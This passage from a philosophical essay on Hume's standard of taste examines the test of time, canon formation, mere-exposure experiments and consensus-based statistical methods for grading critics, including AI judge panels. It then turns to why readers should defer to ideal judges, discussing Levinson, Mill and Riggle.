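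Publishers still issue new editions of the Scottish poet William McGonagall's verse more than a century after his death, because readers find it so entertainingly bad. Robson uses him to argue against the philosopher Anthony Savile, who thinks a work passes the test of time if it holds people's attention in its own right. McGonagall's poems do that, so Robson concludes that the test must count favourable judgments, and relies on suitable critics to make them. Windsor can't rely on such critics, because the chain is supposed to identify them, but doesn't need them here, since ordinary readers laugh at McGonagall too.

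### Whose consent?

Hume appeals to the "uniform consent and experience of nations and ages", but his great authors come almost entirely from Greece, Rome and western Europe. In 1989 the philosopher Richard Shusterman accused Hume and Kant of presenting "social privilege as nature". On this view, the consent that Hume calls universal comes from a privileged class, and he mistakes the effects of its education for human nature. In his European Society for Aesthetics paper, Zahrádka draws on Shusterman to argue that Hume's supposedly unprejudiced critic has the prejudices that the critic's own culture considers natural.

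Hume's remarks about Terence, the Roman comic playwright, support the charge. Hume says that Terence and Virgil hold a "universal, undisputed empire over the minds of men". A few paragraphs later he says that French and English people do not enjoy Terence's *Andria*, because the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage. A man of learning, he explains, can allow for ancient customs, but a common audience can't. Learned readers apparently did the most to keep Terence's reputation alive.

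The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith argues that privilege affects the canon because people with cultural power tend to belong to the established classes or to serve them, so the texts that survive tend to support those classes' views. Zahrádka doubts that this explains much. He cites Willie van Peer's comparison of *Romeo and Juliet* with its main source, a moralising poem by Arthur Brooke. Brooke urged people to conform to the social order, but Shakespeare's play became canonical instead.

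One pair of works can't show how often this happens, but Robson also argues more generally that most works by privileged artists who supported the establishment did not become canonical either. Zahrádka adds that women are rare in the older literary canon because, before 1800, few could get a literary education or publish in the established genres. He thinks this excluded them before their work could be considered for the canon.

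These replies show that privilege was not enough to make a work last, but they don't show that the surviving works please people in general. Suppose schools teach Latin poetry to the sons of one class for four hundred years, and in every generation the boys like Virgil best. This is some evidence that Virgil is better than the other poets on the syllabus, but not that he would please people who never had such schooling. Rules drawn from his poems might only describe what pleases that class. A reader who failed a test based on those rules might lack the education rather than the delicacy.

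### Does repetition create admiration?

People may also admire famous works partly because they see them so often. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they don't remember doing so, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) tested it with pictures from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his Impressionist friends' work. Caillebotte died in 1894 and left the collection to the French state, which eventually accepted some of the pictures and refused the rest.

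Cutting matched 66 pictures from the collection with similar ones by the same artists. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, while some pictures appeared only twice. When 166 students compared the pictures in each pair, they preferred the more often reproduced one 59 per cent of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures.

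Two further studies by Cutting count against the explanation that authors choose better pictures for their books and students can see that they are better. In one, children aged six to nine chose the more reproduced picture only 51 per cent of the time. In the other, Cutting showed a class the rarer picture in each pair four times over 21 lectures and the more common one only once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. The students later chose the more common picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for an earlier class that chose from the same 51 pairs but had not seen the pictures in lectures.

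The children's choices are weak evidence against Hume, because he would expect children to lack practice and comparison. The lecture experiment is stronger evidence. Hume might say that seeing a picture four times counts as practice, but practice should make people better at judging pictures, not just fonder of the ones they have seen most.

Repetition can therefore help keep a painting popular. The pictures from Caillebotte's collection that now belong to the Musée d'Orsay in Paris appeared about 50 times each in the books, and the rest about 10 times each. Students somewhat preferred the museum's pictures, but the preference disappeared when Cutting allowed for how often the books reproduced each picture. By accepting some pictures and refusing others, French officials in the 1890s may have influenced which ones people like today.

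But Cutting compared pictures with similar ones by the same artist, and Hume admits that taste is uncertain when works are close in merit. A shift of nine percentage points between two similar Monets does not show that repetition could make Ogilby seem as good as Milton.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues tested whether people also come to like bad art more when they see it repeatedly. They showed people landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and the popular American painter Thomas Kinkade, whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, people who had seen the paintings more often liked Kinkade's less and Millais's more. The paper's abstract, which Improbable Research quotes in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art and The Museum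 of Bad Art* (2013), mentions only the result for bad art.

This result supports the test of time. If people grow tired of bad paintings, publicity alone is unlikely to keep them in favour for centuries. But the evidence comes from only two painters, who differ in period and style as well as in quality. The researchers also had to decide in advance that Kinkade was the bad one.

Meskin and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they looked for another bad painter for their follow-up experiments. They considered Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had described as flagrantly tasteless, but after a while they began to like the paintings. They then rejected the paintings as examples of bad art, because by their own criteria people should like bad art less as they see more of it. The original result for Kinkade doesn't depend on this choice. But if researchers keep only the paintings that people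 come to dislike, they repeat Hume's circle on a small scale, because their experiments are bound to show that people come to dislike bad art.

Other people's choices can make a work popular too. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which visitors to a website listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some visitors couldn't see others' choices. The rest were split into groups and saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The same song could become a hit in one group and do badly in another, because early downloads attracted more. Quality still made some difference, since the songs that did best among visitors who couldn't see others' choices seldom did badly in the groups, and the worst seldom did well.

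Fame in a single market is therefore weak evidence that a work is better than its close rivals. Fame in several separate markets is much better evidence, because a work is unlikely to get the same lucky start in all of them. Hume's appeal to many nations would provide such evidence if each nation had discovered Homer for itself. But Paris and London inherited Homer and his reputation from Athens and Rome, so they are more like later members of one group than separate groups. Still, an experiment with new songs can't show whether a lucky hit would keep its admirers for centuries.

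Robson replies to the exposure experiments that repetition also influences our first-hand judgments, so its effect gives us no reason to trust those judgments more than the test of time. That is true, but it doesn't help Windsor much, because the chain needs lasting admiration to be good evidence of quality, not just as good as one viewer's opinion.

### Separate worlds of taste

Windsor's suggestion of a separate list of marks for each art is part of a larger proposal to replace Hume's single standard with several worlds of taste. Each world would consist of people who share feelings about some kind of art, with its own test of time and its own rules. Hume leaves some room for this in his *Treatise*, where he says that things may please us by custom as well as by nature. But Hume demands that critics forget their own circumstances, whereas a good judge in one of Windsor's worlds would share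 the artist's manners and opinions and be disposed to enjoy that kind of work.

The Baule people of West Africa may be an example of such a world. According to Zahrádka, they value visual art for expressing the ideals of village life, such as health, cleanliness and hard work. A carving that the Baule had admired for generations could serve as a model for judging other Baule carvings, whether or not outsiders liked it.

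This proposal answers Shusterman's charge, because the admirers of Latin comedy would no longer claim to speak for everyone. But it also weakens the test of time. Hume trusted foreigners and later generations because they do not share the loyalties and fashions of a work's first audience. The members of one of Windsor's worlds have probably seen the same pictures and heard the same praise, so it is harder to tell whether they agree because the works are good.

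It is also unclear who belongs to each world. If people join Kinkade's world by enjoying Kinkade, his paintings are certain to pass its test, and Ogilby's verse would pass just as easily among the few who like Ogilby. Ogilby could fail in a larger world, such as everyone who cares about English poetry. But that world would also include people with very different educations and tastes, whose disagreements were the reason for dividing taste into separate worlds.

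## Can judges be graded from their agreement with one another?

Statisticians can estimate each judge's reliability and the right answers at the same time, without an answer key. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* describes this as losing the key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most. Unlike the circle that Hume's critics describe, these methods don't start by assuming which works or which judges are good.

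### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with errors in patients' records. Several doctors may assess the same patient and disagree, and often nobody can look up the true answer. Applied to critics who call plays good or bad, their algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess the answers, usually by taking the majority verdict on each play.
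2. Score each critic against the guesses, by counting how often the critic praises the plays currently marked good and how often the critic praises those marked bad.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the critics with better scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers and the scores stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that make the observed verdicts most probable.

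The weights in step 3 come from probability theory. If a critic is right 90 per cent of the time, the critic's praise multiplies the odds that a play is good by 9, because 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Praise from a critic who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Five such critics together multiply the odds by about 7.6, so one critic who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs all five, and step 3 can overturn the majority verdict from step 1.

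Scoring critics separately on good and bad plays also helps when they are harsh or generous. Suppose a harsh critic praises half of the good plays and only 5 per cent of the bad ones. Praise from this critic multiplies the odds that a play is good by 10, but a bad review multiplies the odds that it is bad by only 1.9.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists who ask people about local beliefs have a similar problem, because they know neither the right answers nor which people know most. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a solution called cultural consensus theory. They point out that tennis players would agree with one another about tennis more than other people would. People who know an answer all give the same one, while people who don't know it make different guesses.

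In this theory, a judge's competence is the probability that the judge knows the answer to a question. Judges who don't know the answer guess, and on a yes-or-no question half of their guesses are right. A judge with a competence of 0.9 therefore gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. If two judges have competences D₁ and D₂, the probability that they agree is

D₁ × D₂ + (1 − D₁ × D₂) ÷ 2

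The first term covers the questions whose answers both judges know. On the rest, at least one judge is guessing, so they agree half the time. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives D₁ × D₂.

Suppose that three judges give yes-or-no verdicts on a large number of works:

| Judges | Agreement | Doubled, minus 1 | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 86% | 0.72 | D₁ × D₂ |
| 1 and 3 | 77% | 0.54 | D₁ × D₃ |
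| 2 and 3 | 74% | 0.48 | D₂ × D₃ |

Multiplying 0.72 by 0.54 and dividing by 0.48 cancels D₂ and D₃ and leaves D₁² = 0.81, so D₁ is 0.9. Dividing the first two products by 0.9 gives 0.8 for D₂ and 0.6 for D₃. The judges are therefore right 95, 90 and 80 per cent of the time, and we worked this out without knowing the right verdict on any work. Two judges would not have been enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two unknown competences. With more than three judges there are more equations than unknowns, so we use a computer to find the competences that fit the equations best.

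We can then use the judges' competences to work out which answers are probably right. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and all three judges say yes, the odds in favour of yes are 19 × 9 × 4, or 684 to 1. If judges 2 and 3 say yes and judge 1 says no, the odds in favour of yes are 36 to 19, so the best judge has about a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

Romney and colleagues tested the theory on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions and estimated each student's competence only from how often the students agreed with one another. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. With just four students, two of them weak, it recovered 37.

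They also cite a study by James Boster, who led people through gardens in an Aguaruna community and asked them to name each manioc plant. The people who agreed most with the others were also the most likely to give the same names when he asked them again. Wine competitions could check whether the judges who repeat their own scores are also the ones who agree with one another.

### Good judges and perverse ones

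The three-judge example has a second solution. Competences of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.6 give the same three products, because the minus signs cancel. The judges are then right only 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, and every work that seemed good from their verdicts is bad. The agreement rates are the same whether the judges have excellent taste or consistently prefer the worse work.

Adding judges or verdicts doesn't solve this problem. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) show in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* that it arises whenever statisticians estimate error rates without knowing the true categories. If we swap the names of two categories and adjust the error rates to match, the model fits the data exactly as well as before. To choose between the two versions, a statistician has to add a constraint from outside the data, for example that a correct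 classification is more probable than an incorrect one.

Researchers usually add the assumption that judges tend to be right. Romney and colleagues do not allow competence to be negative. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic's software for the Dawid-Skene model, described in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), starts from a weak assumption that each rater is right 60 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the model to panels of AI judges (AI models that grade the outputs of other AI models) and chooses whichever solution agrees better with the majority vote.

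Hume can justify a similar assumption because he thinks human nature disposes people to enjoy good work. A reader with no delicacy would then judge at chance or slightly better, and would not systematically prefer bad work.

Someone who rejects this view of human nature could instead use an undisputed case, such as Milton's superiority to Ogilby. If all three judges prefer Milton, their agreement is 684 times more probable under the first solution than under the second. But if only judge 1 prefers Milton, the case slightly favours the second solution, so using several undisputed cases would be safer. Either way, the observer needs to know very little about which works are good, much less than Hume's critics suppose.

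### Two schools of taste

The theory also assumes that everyone answers from the same body of beliefs. To check this, Romney and colleagues put the corrected agreement rates in a table, with a row and a column for each person, and calculate the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one underlying pattern explains. If there is one consensus, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and nobody should have a negative competence. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

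Guatemalan answers about disease passed the check on contagion but failed it on hot and cold medicines. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, the first pattern explained 69 per cent of the variance and the second 8 per cent. When 23 of them said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the first two patterns explained 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people came out with negative values. Romney and colleagues wondered whether there were two cultures, so they analysed the other 12 people alone. They still found no consensus, and concluded that these people shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold.

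Suppose that Ann and Al belong to one school of taste and Bea and Ben to another. Members of the same school agree on 90 per cent of works, which becomes 0.8 after the correction. If the schools care about unrelated qualities, members of different schools agree on half of the works, which becomes 0. The first two eigenvalues are then equal, at 1.6 each, so the check detects two schools.

If the schools have opposite tastes, members of different schools might agree on only 10 per cent of works, which becomes −0.8. The first eigenvalue is now 3.2 and the others are 0, as they would be if all four people agreed. The solution differs only in its signs, with two of the four people having negative competence. We can treat Ann and Al as competent and the other two as perverse, or the reverse, and both fit the numbers equally well. Choosing the solution that agrees with the majority would favour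 whichever school had more members.

Researchers who use the theory therefore have to check the signs. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies it to survey answers to study how well AI models match people's views. The paper calculates competence from the size of each respondent's value and ignores its sign. This is harmless when all the values have the same sign, but if some were negative, a respondent who consistently rejected the consensus would count as highly competent.

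Newer versions of the theory allow for several groups, each with its own consensus. Gürkan (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, describes a model for groups that hold incompatible beliefs, so that there can be several "ground truths". *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) also uses a model with more than one consensus. Such models could identify the members of each of Windsor's separate worlds of taste from their ratings. But they measure each person's competence against the consensus of that person's own group, so they can't establish that the admirers of one kind of art have better taste than the admirers of another.

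### Shared errors

Both methods assume that judges make their mistakes independently. If judges share a mistake, the methods count it as knowledge. The one question that Romney and colleagues' method got wrong was whether an actor called Burton had played Spartacus. He had not, but most of the students thought he had. The researchers admit that they can never fully guard against such errors.

Shared errors can also make the wrong judges look competent. Suppose ten people award medals to wines. Eight judge by the weight of the bottle, and the other two taste the wine and are always right. If weight has nothing to do with quality, and half the bottles are heavy, the eight always agree with one another and agree with the tasters half the time. Cultural consensus theory then assigns the eight a competence of 1 and the two tasters a competence of 0. The eigenvalue check may not detect the problem,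 since the first eigenvalue is 8, the second is 2, and nobody has a negative competence.

AI judges have this problem to a large extent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes it to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused instructions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong about fewer than one.

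Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. When the models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. The Dawid-Skene algorithm did not solve the problem. It got 70.7 per cent of the answers right on this task, while a simple majority vote got 72.0 per cent, although it did slightly better than majority voting on another task.

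People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth four to six independent ones. Ten critics who went to the same universities and read one another's reviews may be worth fewer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate models shared even more of their errors. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. This is sensible because judges can agree through a shared mistake as well as through shared knowledge. But to grade judges of poetry, an organiser would need some poems whose merit is already settled, probably more than the one or two that are enough to rule out perverse judges.

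### Consensus as a standard

Despite these limits, the methods answer part of the circularity charge. If judges share a standard and make independent mistakes, an observer who starts with only one or two undisputed cases can grade the judges and the works together, even though the grades of each depend on the grades of the other.

However, the observer finds a consensus. In the Guatemalan study, the researchers wanted to know what people there believed about contagion, so the shared belief was the right answer even if a doctor would have disagreed. In the students' test, the consensus was evidence about facts that the researchers could look up. It is unclear which of these cases taste resembles. If it resembles the first, the method can find out what a group of readers approves of, but a group that admired Ogilby would have a consensus too. If it resembles the second, the consensus is only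 evidence of which works are good, and researchers can't look up the answers to check it.

Hume seems closer to the first view, since he says that the joint verdict *is* the standard. But he means the verdict of people with the five marks, whereas these methods favour people who agree most with the rest of the group. A critic who notices what nobody else does will get a low score. Selecting raters this way might well have excluded both of Sancho's kinsmen, who were proved right only when the cask was emptied.

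Romney and colleagues say that their model is for shared beliefs and not for "idiosyncratic preferences", but some preferences are shared too. Analytis and colleagues collected Bordeaux ratings from critics and amateurs, and found a correlation of 0.60 among critics and 0.27 among amateurs. If everyone were following one standard, and the critics followed it more closely, the correlation between a critic and an amateur should be roughly the square root of 0.60 × 0.27, or 0.40. It was 0.36, so amateurs agreed more with critics than with one another, as we would expect if there were mostly one consensus and the critics were better at following it. The consensus might still be about which châteaux are famous.

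Recent models separate some of what a raw agreement rate combines. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), designed for assessments that depend on human raters, estimates each rater's consistency and style of marking together with the quality of the work. It also measures how closely two raters agree in the underlying scores it infers for them, rather than in the marks they gave. An organiser could use it to work out whether two raters disagree because one is careless or because they value different things, but not to decide whose values to prefer.

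Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, uses agreement to grade judges of fact but not judges of taste. Twelve AI models wrote sets of analogies and scored one another's work for factual accuracy, beauty and several other qualities. For accuracy, Nordfors gave more credit to models whose scores fitted the common pattern. The game's overall ratings correlated at 0.98 with the models' results on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written questions with an answer key. For beauty, Nordfors says that agreement is only shared convention, and that rewarding it would "launder conformity into competence". Nordfors instead checked whether each model kept to its own ranking when the score assigned to a reference example changed. Like the blind repeats in wine competitions, this tests consistency, and Nordfors accepts that consistency does not make a judge right.

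Hume would reply that agreement about beauty also reflects human nature. Ratings from a single group can't settle this, but researchers could apply these methods separately to groups of readers who have different educations and little contact between them. If the groups ranked the same works similarly, convention would be a less likely explanation.

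## Why should anyone defer to a true judge?

Suppose we have found the true judges, either through long-admired works or through their agreement with one another, and they recommend Milton to a woman who likes detective stories. She may accept that they have finer taste than she does and still not see why she should change what she reads. Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that this was the "real problem" with Hume's essay. Even if our way of finding the judges were faultless, someone who enjoys other things would need a reason to care what they enjoy.

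### Levinson's answer

Levinson thinks we should care about the judges' opinions only if following them would bring us more aesthetic pleasure, as *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2010) explains. He means pleasure in a broad sense. According to van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, Levinson asks whether people find an experience worthwhile, which allows for great works that are harrowing to look at, such as Picasso's *Guernica*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

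1. Works that have won lasting admiration in many places are probably masterworks.
2. Masterworks offer unusually rewarding experiences to people who appreciate them fully.
3. Critics who appreciate masterworks fully are good at finding such rewards in other works.
4. People are enough alike that what rewards these critics would also reward us, if we learned to appreciate it.
5. The critics' approval of a work is therefore evidence that it would reward us, so we have a reason to try it.

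The first step faces the doubts already raised about the test of time. The second relies on reports from an unusual group. *Paradise Lost* has more than ten thousand lines, and most people who call it rewarding finished it. We hear less from those who gave up early. Appreciation also takes time that people could spend on something else. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* points out that some avant-garde art needs years of preparation, and finds no evidence that its admirers get more pleasure from it than other people get from accessible art.

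Harrowing works raise another difficulty for Levinson, who has to say what makes looking at *Guernica* worthwhile if it isn't pleasant. According to van der Berg, Shelley argues that a painting's power to shock and unsettle people can't fully explain its value in the way that its power to please them could. Adding that true judges value the experience would not help, because the reader of detective stories is asking why the judges' values should matter to her.

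Levinson's third step assumes that skill carries over from masterworks to other works. The philosopher Dominic Lopes objects that real experts are specialists whose skills belong to a particular art and activity. Someone who appreciates Homer fully may be a good guide to other epics but no help with comic books. The step is much safer if we choose critics separately for each kind of art.

### From their reward to ours

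The fourth step is the most doubtful, because people's tastes may differ too much. In *Hume's Real Problem* (2003), a reply to Levinson, Jeffrey Wieand doubted that people can change their taste much. He thought that the judges mainly show us whether our taste is good or bad, according to how far we agree with them. If he is right, the reader of detective stories learns from the judges that her taste is poor, but she can do little to improve it.

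*A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* argues that a person would have no reason to care that a true judge has better taste unless better taste would help her get something she wanted. Its example is women who have four kinds of colour receptor in their eyes instead of three. They can distinguish colours that look identical to other people, so a wall that seems evenly painted to everyone else might look blotchy to them. The rest of us do not feel that we ought to see the blotches too.

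The essay also suggests a way to tell when the judges' advice is useful. If we plotted how much each person could enjoy a certain work, the result might be a bell curve. Good judges tell us roughly where the average lies, but each of us may be some distance from it. Assume that two works have the same spread, and that how much people enjoy one is unrelated to how much they enjoy the other. If the averages are three standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures the spread), only about 2 per cent of people would prefer the work with the lower average. With a gap of one standard deviation, 24 per cent would, and with a gap of a quarter of one, 43 per cent. The judges could then guide nearly everyone in choosing between Milton and Ogilby, but would be little help in choosing between two good novels.

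The graph may also have two peaks. In the essay's hypothetical example, many people thought Britney Spears terrible when she was new, and another large group thought her quite good. An average would then match hardly anyone's opinion. Researchers could find out how widely people's present enjoyment varies, but Levinson's argument depends on what people *could* learn to enjoy, which is much harder to measure.

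Even if the reader could learn to enjoy what the judges enjoy, she might be worse off. Shelley points out that true judges take no great pleasure in mediocre works, so if pleasure is what matters, they miss something other people have. Hume says that much inferior work is painful to people who know the best. Suppose the reader now gets 6 units of enjoyment from each of 40 detective stories a year, or 240 in all. After much study she gets 9 from each great novel, but she has time for only 20 a year and detective stories now bore her, so her total falls to 180. These numbers are invented and could easily favor the great novels instead, but Levinson has to show that they usually would. His argument gives her a better reason to try Milton than to become a true judge.

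### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that might show whether changing one's taste to match a true judge's would be worthwhile. By this test, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not from a sense of duty. Mill's judges qualify by having experienced both pleasures. They do not need Hume's five marks, and we can identify them without knowing which pleasure is better.

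Knowing both pleasures is harder than it sounds, though. Mill said that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher. Critics can lose capacities too, and one who is bored by detective stories may no longer know what it is like to be gripped by one. The best witnesses are therefore people who still enjoy both Milton and detective stories. They may have no fixed preference, and choose Milton on a quiet Sunday and a detective story on the train.

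Many people study Milton at school and never read him again. They seem to have tried both pleasures and chosen detective stories. A defender of Milton could say that they never really appreciated him, but if the only evidence for this is that they don't prefer him, Mill's test can't fail and we are back in Hume's circle. A teacher could avoid this by first checking that pupils follow Milton's sentences and recognise his allusions, and only then asking which they would rather read. Some pupils might understand him well and still choose the detective story.

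### Hume's own answer

Hume thinks that everyone approves of delicacy, and that people can't be satisfied with themselves while they suspect that some beauty or fault has escaped them. This could motivate the reader of detective stories if she suspects she has missed something. But approving of an ability doesn't usually give people a reason to acquire it or to imitate those who have it. Most of us admire marathon runners, for example, but don't want to train with them.

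Hume's remarks about teaching give her a better reason. He says many people have only a "faint and dubious perception of beauty" when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. A critic might show her how Milton delays a verb until the end of a long sentence, and she can find out in a minute whether she likes the effect. If she does, she no longer has to take the critic's word for it.

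But the critic's praise might itself cause some of the pleasure. Haverals and Martin's readers chose an AI-written passage more often when it carried Queneau's name, and praise from an admired critic could influence readers similarly. The reader can partly check this. If she begins to notice and enjoy similar effects in poems nobody has praised to her, the critic has probably taught her to see something.

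### Belief, choice and feeling

A reader can defer to the true judges by believing that *Paradise Lost* is a great poem because they say so, by choosing to read it on their advice, or by trying to feel what they feel. Hume's theory makes the belief fairly easy to justify. Although a sentiment can't be true or false, whether the true judges agree about a poem is a matter of fact. The reader can learn this from other people, as she can learn the height of Teneriffe, but the belief alone won't give her any enjoyment.

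Feeling is different, because a reader can't enjoy a poem just by deciding to. Nehamas (2000), in *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, says that Odysseus could not have had a sailor listen to the sirens for him. Nehamas also denies that a critic can prove a work beautiful by listing its features, since the obsessive social detail that gives Proust's novel its power is boring in the Goncourt brothers' diaries. A follower of Hume could reply that the detail serves a purpose in the novel that it doesn't serve in the diaries. That may explain the difference, but a reader who accepts the explanation may still be bored by Proust.

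The case for deferring is strongest when a reader is choosing what to read. Nehamas thinks that when we call a work beautiful, we are guessing that more time with it will be worthwhile. If so, critics who praise a poem are making a kind of prediction, and the reader can act on it by spending an evening with the poem, without pretending to share their feelings. Levinson's argument requires only this limited deference, since he treats critics' approval as evidence, and the reader's own experience can later outweigh it.

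It is less clear when she may stop rereading. Hume says that a first reading is confused, so the judges can always tell her to read the poem again. If they also reject every unfavourable verdict as premature, nothing she experiences could count against their advice. She could agree beforehand to read the poem three times and then trust her own response.

### Can we know what our better selves would enjoy?

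Levinson's fourth step concerns what would reward us once we had learned to appreciate it, so Kieran's doubts about our ideal selves apply to it directly. A man of twenty-five might find Philip Larkin's poems dreary. With better taste he would hear their rhythms more exactly, but the years of reading might also make him gloomier or more patient, and his response could depend on whether his father had died. The judges can't tell him how he would change or how he would then respond to the poems. Kieran considers giving our ideal selves superhuman abilities, but thinks this solves only part of the problem and removes a main reason for using ideal critics.

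Van der Berg suggests that philosophers who explain artistic value by pleasure could reply by using ideal critics to define which works are good and leaving it to real critics to advise people. This may save the definition, but it doesn't answer Levinson's problem, because the reader wanted to know why the judges' pleasure should matter to her. A better reply is that evidence can be useful even when it falls well short of knowledge. If one in ten of the books she picks herself delights her, but three in ten of a critic's recommendations do, she should listen to the critic, even though most of the recommendations will disappoint her.

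Nehamas also worries that people may not be able to tell whether their taste has improved. He once thought television vulgar and boring, and later considered the police series *Homicide* a worthy competitor to the novels of Ian McEwan. He asks whether he should judge this change by his old standards or his new ones. Someone whose taste had got worse might be just as pleased. Mill's test could help, provided the person can still enjoy what they used to.

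### Would perfect taste make everyone the same?

If everyone followed the true judges successfully, we might all end up liking the same things. Nehamas calls this prospect a nightmare and says that it would be a "desolate, desperate world". In 2010 Levinson took up the worry himself, because he thinks that people's preferences in art are part of who they are. He gave three reasons for thinking that people with perfect taste could still differ:

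- They would have reached it by different routes, having once loved different lesser works.
- They could have different favourites among works that they all considered equally good.
- Their memories would give them different experiences of the same work.

Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, finds all of these too weak. Levinson had defined a person's aesthetic personality as all of their preferences, which excludes their history and the character of their experiences. If people's experiences differed without ever affecting their choices, nobody would notice, and much of the value of being distinctive would be lost. As for favourites, one critic may want to look at a Warhol today while another would rather see a Motherwell, but such passing choices may have little to do with who they are.

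This last objection is weaker if the preferences persist. Two judges might agree that Ovid and Horace are equally good, while one rereads Ovid every year and the other rereads Horace. Riggle acknowledges in a note that Levinson could make this reply by appealing to the differences of temperament that Hume describes. The reply would preserve much of a critic's individuality, at least for critics who have many equally good works to choose from.

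Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that sharing a taste is bad. He asks us to imagine a world in which everyone sincerely loves the same things. Every room would be in our style and every song would delight us, so it is hard to see what would be so terrible about it. Suppose someone is deciding whether to get to know Schubert's piano sonatas or Brahms's, and hears that a person with the same taste has chosen Schubert. Choosing Brahms would make her taste unique, but this seems a poor reason to choose him. Riggle says we may have other reasons to want to be different, but they don't show that the true judge's taste is less than ideal.

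### Love for particular works

Riggle thinks there is a more serious reason not to want perfect taste. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, Radiohead and the painter Giorgio Morandi, and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. Oscar, an ideal critic, offers to perfect Oliver's taste so that he can appreciate everything worth appreciating. Oliver is afraid of losing his attachment to the works he loves, which reflect his ideals and his sense of who he is, though he wouldn't mind if thousands of other people already had the same tastes.

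Love can also make people less interested in other beauty. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he did not envy Italians their skies. Riggle thinks the ideal of appreciating as much as possible gets something important wrong, because it makes Burchfield's devotion look like a distraction.

Riggle considers several ways a true judge might make room for love. Nobody could love Proust, ball gowns, hip hop and death metal at once. A judge could specialise in one kind of art and love everything lovable in it, but would give up the wider range that was supposed to make the ideal attractive. A judge also couldn't simply imagine loving each work, because strong attachments limit what people can imagine loving. A referee gave Riggle the counterexample of Marty Friedman, who left the heavy metal band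 Megadeth and became a star of Japanese pop. Riggle replies that Friedman lost interest in heavy metal as he became passionate about pop, so he did not love both at once.

The reply that Riggle finds most promising is that true judges can admire works they don't love. He still doubts that people can put their attachments aside without losing something essential to appreciation. But his own example suggests that admiration is often enough. He thinks highly of Shakespeare, but says he wouldn't be much bothered if he woke up one day thinking less of him, whereas he would mind if this happened with Proust. If he can judge Shakespeare well without loving him, a critic could presumably do the same with many other authors.

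Riggle admits that his case is inconclusive, and that Hume's judges could still settle disputes about which works are good even if nobody should try to become a true judge. His objection gives Oliver little reason not to take the judges' advice now and then. Oliver can try Hemingway for a weekend and go back to Proust on Monday. If he begins to like Proust less, he is entitled to stop following the advice, because he has lost something that a count of the masterpieces he appreciates would not measure.

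### Blameless differences and clusters of critics

Hume's blameless differences include preferences for particular styles. People differ in whether they are moved by the sublime or by mockery, and in whether they like concise prose or a rich, flowing style. Hume writes that "we choose our favourite author as we do our friend," because the author resembles us, and he thinks it would be futile for a young man to try to share an older man's feelings.

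These differences mostly affect how much we like a work, so they can't make Ogilby as good as Milton. Hume also thinks it a mistake for critics who prefer one kind of writing to condemn all the others. And a difference is blameless only if neither side has a defect such as prejudice or lack of practice. We can look for some of these defects by asking a reader who dislikes Horace what his admirers see in him. If she describes it accurately and still prefers Ovid, the difference is more likely due to temperament.

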